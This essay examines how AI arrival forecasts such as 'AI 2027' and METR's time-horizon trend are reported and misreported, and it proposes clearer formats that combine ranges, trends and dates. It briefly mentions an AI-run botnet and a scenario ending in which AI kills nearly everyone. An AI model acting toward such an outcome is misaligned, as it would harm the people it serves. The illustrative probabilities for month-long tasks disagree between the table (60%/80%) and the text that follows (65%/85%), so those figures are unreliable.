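A precaution that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *B* if AI comes early is worth taking when the chance of early arrival is above *C*/*B*. Amodei puts the possible damage from an AI-run botnet at hundreds of billions of dollars. A security programme that cost $2 billion and would prevent half of a $200 billion loss would be worth funding if the chance of early arrival were above 2%. Most of the money would still be useful if AI came late, because the same defences work against human attackers.

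Slowing AI down has bigger downsides than improving security. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay, so a long pause is justified only at a higher probability of disaster than better security is. A pause of a few weeks has much smaller downsides and is easier to undo. Planners who are unsure of the date can begin with reversible measures that have small downsides, and use the time to prepare the others so that they can introduce them quickly.

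## How to report forecasts: trends, ranges and dates

Ministers, funders and voters mostly see AI forecasts in headlines and short summaries, which have room for about one number, so forecasters have to choose which number to give. Toby Ord thinks a single year is usually a bad choice, but *AI 2027* has one in its title.

### What a single year leaves out

Ord, in his essay for Forethought, thinks most people take a year named in a forecast as the date from which they can complain that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope readers will take it as a median.

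If he is right, forecasters who honestly name a single year will probably look wrong, almost whichever year they choose. In the invented forecast used earlier to explain medians, 2028 is the most likely year, but there is a 72% chance that powerful AI won't have arrived by the end of it. A forecaster who names the median, the end of 2030, has a 50% chance of seeing that date pass without powerful AI. Naming the end of 2050 cuts that risk to 10%, but wouldn't warn anyone that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2028.

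Ord worries that after a forecast misses, people may write off the forecaster and everyone else who worried about the same thing, even if the forecaster had said all along that a miss was likely. He expects some of this during 2027, because many people have heard of *AI 2027* and many outlets reported it as a precise prediction. If powerful AI then comes in 2035, the people who know most about its dangers may have lost the influence they need.

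Forecasts given as single years can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord believes both statements. The first speaker gives extra weight to early arrival because it would matter so much, while the second goes by probability alone.

The gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the two events. In his interview with AXRP, Eli Lifland's medians for Automated Coder and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. This happens because each wait has a long tail of possible delays, which makes the median for the two waits combined longer than the sum of their medians. A reader who subtracted one date from the other would think that society had more than twice as long to adjust as Lifland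 estimated. Forecasters who care about the time between two events should state their median for it directly.

Forecasts of exact dates also become outdated quickly. In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, Lifland gives 2032 as his median for Automated Coder, but in April he had already moved that median to an earlier date. He warned listeners that new evidence had come in and told them where to find his latest forecast. Anyone who quoted 2032 without that warning was repeating a forecast he had already replaced.

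### How 2027 became a prediction

The year in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) was Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the team started writing in early 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 partly because, according to Lifland, moving the whole story by a year would have taken a lot of work, and partly because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, gave both reasons when he announced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

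Using the most likely year is defensible if readers know that's what it is. But a story that takes the most likely course at every step will include too few surprises. Lifland's example is a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any one month, so the story never includes it, yet it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once in two years. Many of the surprises that people can think of, such as a war over Taiwan or a strict new law, would slow AI down, so a story that omits them tends to give dates that are too early. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more of them, though critics would then have called each one far-fetched.

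The scenario reached millions of people, including the American vice-president, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, far more than the team had expected. Lifland says the title helped to focus readers on the date, also more than the team had expected. On balance he is pleased, because many people came to believe that powerful AI could arrive soon, as the team intended. Others fixed on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast. The team had written two endings partly to avoid seeming sure how things would go.

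In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published its new forecasting model, and the press reported it as a retreat. On 7 January, TechCentral.ie published *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a story from *The Guardian*, said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

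The least accurate report was in the magazine *Inc.* Its article, which a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), begins with the false claim that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Kokotajlo's scenario was published in April 2025. In it, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, and in the worse of the two endings AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Nobody had predicted the end of the world for 2027, yet within two weeks of each other TechCentral.ie gave the new date as 2030 and *Inc.* gave it as 2034.

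The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January that listed three kinds of error. *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different kind of figure in the new one, which exaggerated the change. The same four had also credited Kokotajlo with a date that the model's website calculated from Lifland's assumptions, although a note beside the graph named Lifland. The team has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's figures first.

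The correction is accurate, but the authors deserve part of the blame. They concede that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. The introduction to *AI 2027* also calls the scenario their best guess and says they aimed for predictive accuracy, so reporters had some reason to call it a prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had only been the most likely year, about six weeks before the January stories came out. A caveat on the original page evidently does little to change what people write when they go by the title.

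Both men moved their dates earlier again during 2026, so anyone who relaxed after reading the January headlines about a delay would soon have been relying on outdated forecasts.

### Misread trends

A trend sets no deadline that could be missed, but people also misread trends, usually by changing what is growing. In March 2025, METR found that the *length of software tasks* that AI completes half the time had been doubling about every seven months. IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* reported that the "capabilities" of leading models were doubling at that rate. In February 2026, Sky News said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, in a story that Coast FM republished as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

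The Sky News story then explains quite accurately what METR measures, and notes that a 50% success rate would be useless to most businesses. It also quotes Joel Becker of METR saying he and his colleagues were increasingly nervous about the measurements they were publishing. So the reporter understood the chart, and the mistake appeared only in the one-line summary, which is the part most people remember.

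O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) made the same mistake in a longer calculation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They converted a doubling of task length every seven months into AI that becomes "over three times more capable each year" and over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, since 2^(12/7) is about 3.3 and 2^(72/7) is about 1,250, but these are ratios between task lengths, not levels of capability.

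O'Neill and colleagues project that AI in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which would make GPT-5 25 times as capable as GPT-4. On a test of general intelligence that they cite elsewhere in the paper, however, GPT-5 scores only about twice as high as GPT-4. Neither ratio measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. O'Neill and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. But even if it held for every task in the economy, completing tasks twice as long would not show that an AI was twice as capable, for the reasons Lewis gives.

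The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. It was more careful than most because it put "harder" in quotation marks and showed that the number came from dividing three hours by two seconds.

Other readers report the doubling but apply it to all work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* observes that many people took the original paper to predict the automation of much of the economy within five years, although its tasks were all technical. On Gary Marcus's newsletter, *The latest AI scaling graph* criticises social media posts for the same generalisation, but accepts that METR's paper did not make it. None of the posts it discusses considered that a result about software might not apply to other work.

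Thomas Kwa writes in his January note for METR that doubling AI's horizon doesn't let it take over twice as much work, because its failures become harder to fix as they become rarer. Suppose a programmer used to step in ten times on a project, for six minutes each time. If a better AI needs help only five times but each problem takes 12 minutes, the programmer still spends an hour helping.

Two accurate descriptions of the same trend can leave very different impressions. *METR Time Horizons* reported that the doubling time for recent models had fallen from seven months to about 3.5. On the old trend, horizons grew 3.3-fold in a year, and on the new one they grow almost 11-fold. A writer could truthfully say that the pace has doubled or that yearly growth has more than tripled, and the second sounds much more alarming. Because growth rates can change, they need dates, just as forecasts do.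 People still quote "every seven months" long after METR's estimate has halved.

A lot of money may now depend on how people interpret the chart. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a *New York Times* article published in *The Indian Express*, describes investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is fading. The article says it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the world's stock markets. A missed date gives people a reason to re-examine a forecast, but they can keep repeating "twice as good every seven months" indefinitely because no measurement could contradict it.

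### How METR words its results

After its 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, METR explained how it tries to prevent such misreadings. It avoids pushing the conclusion its researchers believe is right, because that would mislead people whenever the researchers were wrong. It also avoids publishing the data without interpretation, because readers in a hurry would misunderstand it in predictable ways. METR writes summaries because other people would otherwise write worse ones, and it aims for the most accurate description possible at every length, from one sentence to the full paper.

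The hardest choice was whether the main chart's title should mention that AI slowed programmers down. Leaving this out would have played down inconvenient evidence, because METR trusted its measurement of the slowdown and the result was in some tension with its own earlier finding of rapid progress. The case for the title "Developers Overestimate Speedup" was that METR had stronger evidence that programmers overestimate AI's help than that AI slows them down, and the overestimation was also more likely to hold elsewhere.

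METR expected many people to see the chart without the article, so it put the slowdown in the chart's title and listed limits in the rest of the heading, such as the programmers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of people involved. If the chart hadn't stated a conclusion, people sharing it would have added their own.

METR later reviewed the reaction to its March 2025 time-horizon announcement. Many people had thought the claim covered all tasks, but METR was comfortable making claims only about software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed these limits at length, but METR wished its blog post had been clearer about them. On the page where it now keeps the chart, METR addresses the most common misreadings. It explains, for example, why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. The warning about measurements above 16 hours is on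 the chart itself, so screenshots are more likely to include it.

METR hasn't applied its own advice consistently. One of its November 2026 reports has a title stating that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly (a trend) and getting harder to measure (a limitation). The other report's title, "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", gives the subject but no finding. Other people supplied the finding, much as METR had predicted for charts. Infobae wrote in its headline that Anthropic's models are advancing at twice their former speed. Zvi Mowshowitz added a year, calling his post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Infobae's article does give the full range of 1.3 to 3 times and METR's main reservations, so a news story can include a range even when its headline omits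 it.

Kwa thinks the most important results of the original paper were the slope of the trend and the date it implied for month-long tasks, which was 2030. He cared much less about the horizon of any one model, which is a less robust measurement than the slope. His view also supports naming dates, because he counts a date among the paper's main results. The slope and the date have both changed since then, and the date is now in 2027.

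Kwa also doubts that careful wording can achieve much, because he expects people to strip out the caveats whatever METR writes. That may be too pessimistic, because a limit that forms part of the claim is harder to drop than a caveat in a separate sentence or far from the claim. People would have to rewrite "the software tasks that AI can finish half the time" to turn it into "AI", and some who share it will leave the wording as it is.

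### Words, numbers and trust

A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction suggested that forecasters agree on fixed meanings for words such as "likely". The reader called them "words of estimative probability", a phrase from a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote America's national intelligence estimates. In 1951 that office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

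American intelligence agencies use a fixed scale for probability words, on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means at least 66%. The AI Futures Project wrote in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Readers could take that "probably" to mean a chance as low as 55% or a chance of at least 66%, depending on which scale they are used to.

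A scale also helps only if readers interpret its terms as intended. In a 2014 study in *Nature Climate Change*, David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so strong statements seemed much weaker. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought readers' interpretations closer to what the IPCC meant.

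Giving a numerical range lowered people's trust in a figure and its source only slightly in five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered trust more. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. The results should reassure forecasters who fear that a range will make them look ignorant.

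These results support putting a number next to every probability word. They are weaker evidence about very wide ranges for future events, because van der Bles and colleagues used figures such as unemployment, where the range was fairly narrow and a true value already existed. People might conclude from a range like "between one and 25 years" that the forecaster has no idea, as the policymaker in Ord's essay does. Researchers could test this more directly by showing different groups the same AI forecast as a year, a range or a trend. They would check what each group understood and, once the year had passed, ask again whether people trusted the forecaster.

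### Why dates are still worth giving

*AI 2027* has good reasons for being specific. It describes most claims about the future as frustratingly vague. It makes concrete predictions and asks critics to put their disagreements on record so that people can check years later who was right. It also says that working out a whole story raised new questions, and compares the exercise to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan.

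Publishing a model that gave exact dates also let outsiders find mistakes, which they could not have done with a vague claim such as "AI is moving fast". Lifland told AXRP that a reader called Peter Johnson pointed out problems in the team's forecasting model, and that a longer critique by the blogger titotal led to further changes. There was less debate than hoped, however, and Lifland was disappointed by how few people wrote good rival scenarios.

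A vague trend can't be proved wrong. Becker told Sky News that the situation was serious, fast-moving and accelerating. He may well be right, but he gave no figure that a later measurement could contradict. METR gave a doubling time of seven months, which anyone could check, and later measurements showed that progress was faster. So a forecast can be tested even if it doesn't name the year powerful AI will arrive, provided that it includes a quantity and a date on which to check it.

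Probabilities can be scored as well. The usual rule takes the stated probability *p* and gives a penalty of

(p − x)²

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster really believes that there is a 28% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2028, and is deciding what to say in public.

| What the forecaster says | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
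|---|---|---|---|
| "28% by the end of 2028" | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| "It will come by the end of 2028" (100%) | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| "It won't come before 2029" (0%) | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |

Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe, whatever it is, so they can be accountable without pretending to be certain. A single score shows very little, because an event with a 28% chance will sometimes happen. Forecasts of powerful AI also take years to score. A forecaster who wants people to judge the method sooner should add nearer predictions, such as the time horizon 6 and 12 months ahead.

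Planners also need dates, but the lead-time rule uses the chance of arrival by a given date, not the median date. Two forecasters with the same median could give very different chances for that date.

Some readers thought that *AI 2027* should have used 2029 or 2030, closer to the authors' medians, because if 2027 passes quietly, the public may remember only that the authors were wrong. Others replied that someone who sees a serious risk in 2027 should warn about 2027, even if the event is less likely than not. Both sides have a point, and they conflict mainly because a title has room for only one year. A sentence can include two dates, such as "a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and an even chance by the end of 2030", which gives the early warning without making 2027 seem like a deadline.

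### A fuller form of forecast

A good forecast should contain both a trend and dates. The table rewrites Sky News's claim that AI is getting twice as good every seven months. The probabilities are illustrative and don't come from a published forecast.

| Part | The rewritten claim, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measure | Length of task, in skilled human working time, that the best public AI models can complete |
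| Field | Mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check |
| Success rate | 50% |
| Present level | About 27 hours, perhaps half or twice that |
| Growth | Doubling every 3.6 months; other recent estimates run from 2.9 to 4.3 months, and the trend up to early 2025 was seven |
| Condition | Nobody deliberately slows AI development by much |
| Probabilities | Month-long tasks (167 hours): 60% by the end of 2027, 80% by the end of 2028 |
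| What would change it | About 270 hours in November 2027 would fit the present pace; about 90 would point to a return to the old one |

The range for the present level is the factor of two that METR often found with its earlier tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons at a 50% success rate by up to 35% but raised their horizons at an 80% success rate by up to 100%, so a writer who switches between these rates should give a new range.

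The probabilities come from three scenarios for the growth rate. There is a 65% chance that doubling times stay between 2.9 and 4.3 months, which puts month-long tasks between July and October 2027. There is a 20% chance that doubling times return to seven months, which puts month-long tasks in mid-2028, and a 15% chance that growth stalls. Together, these give a 65% chance of month-long tasks by the end of 2027 and 85% by the end of 2028. If the true horizon today is only half of 27 hours, each date moves one doubling later, so both probabilities fall by about five percentage points. Readers who disagree can say which weight they would change, which is much more useful than arguing over whether 2027 is "realistic".

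The table gives no date for powerful AI because an AI could complete month-long software tasks half the time and still be unreliable, or poor at work that no program can check. A forecast of TED-AI needs its own probabilities and a stated reason for connecting them to this trend. O'Neill and colleagues, and many of the people who shared METR's chart, left that step out.

Editors won't print the full table, so the forecaster should also write a short version, as METR recommends. One sentence could be: "The length of software tasks that AI can finish half the time is doubling about every four months." This is hardly longer than the Sky News version, and it keeps the measure, the field, the success rate and the pace. If there is room for a second sentence, the forecaster could add: "There is roughly a 60% chance that AI will manage month-long software tasks by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance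 that it will take until 2029 or later."
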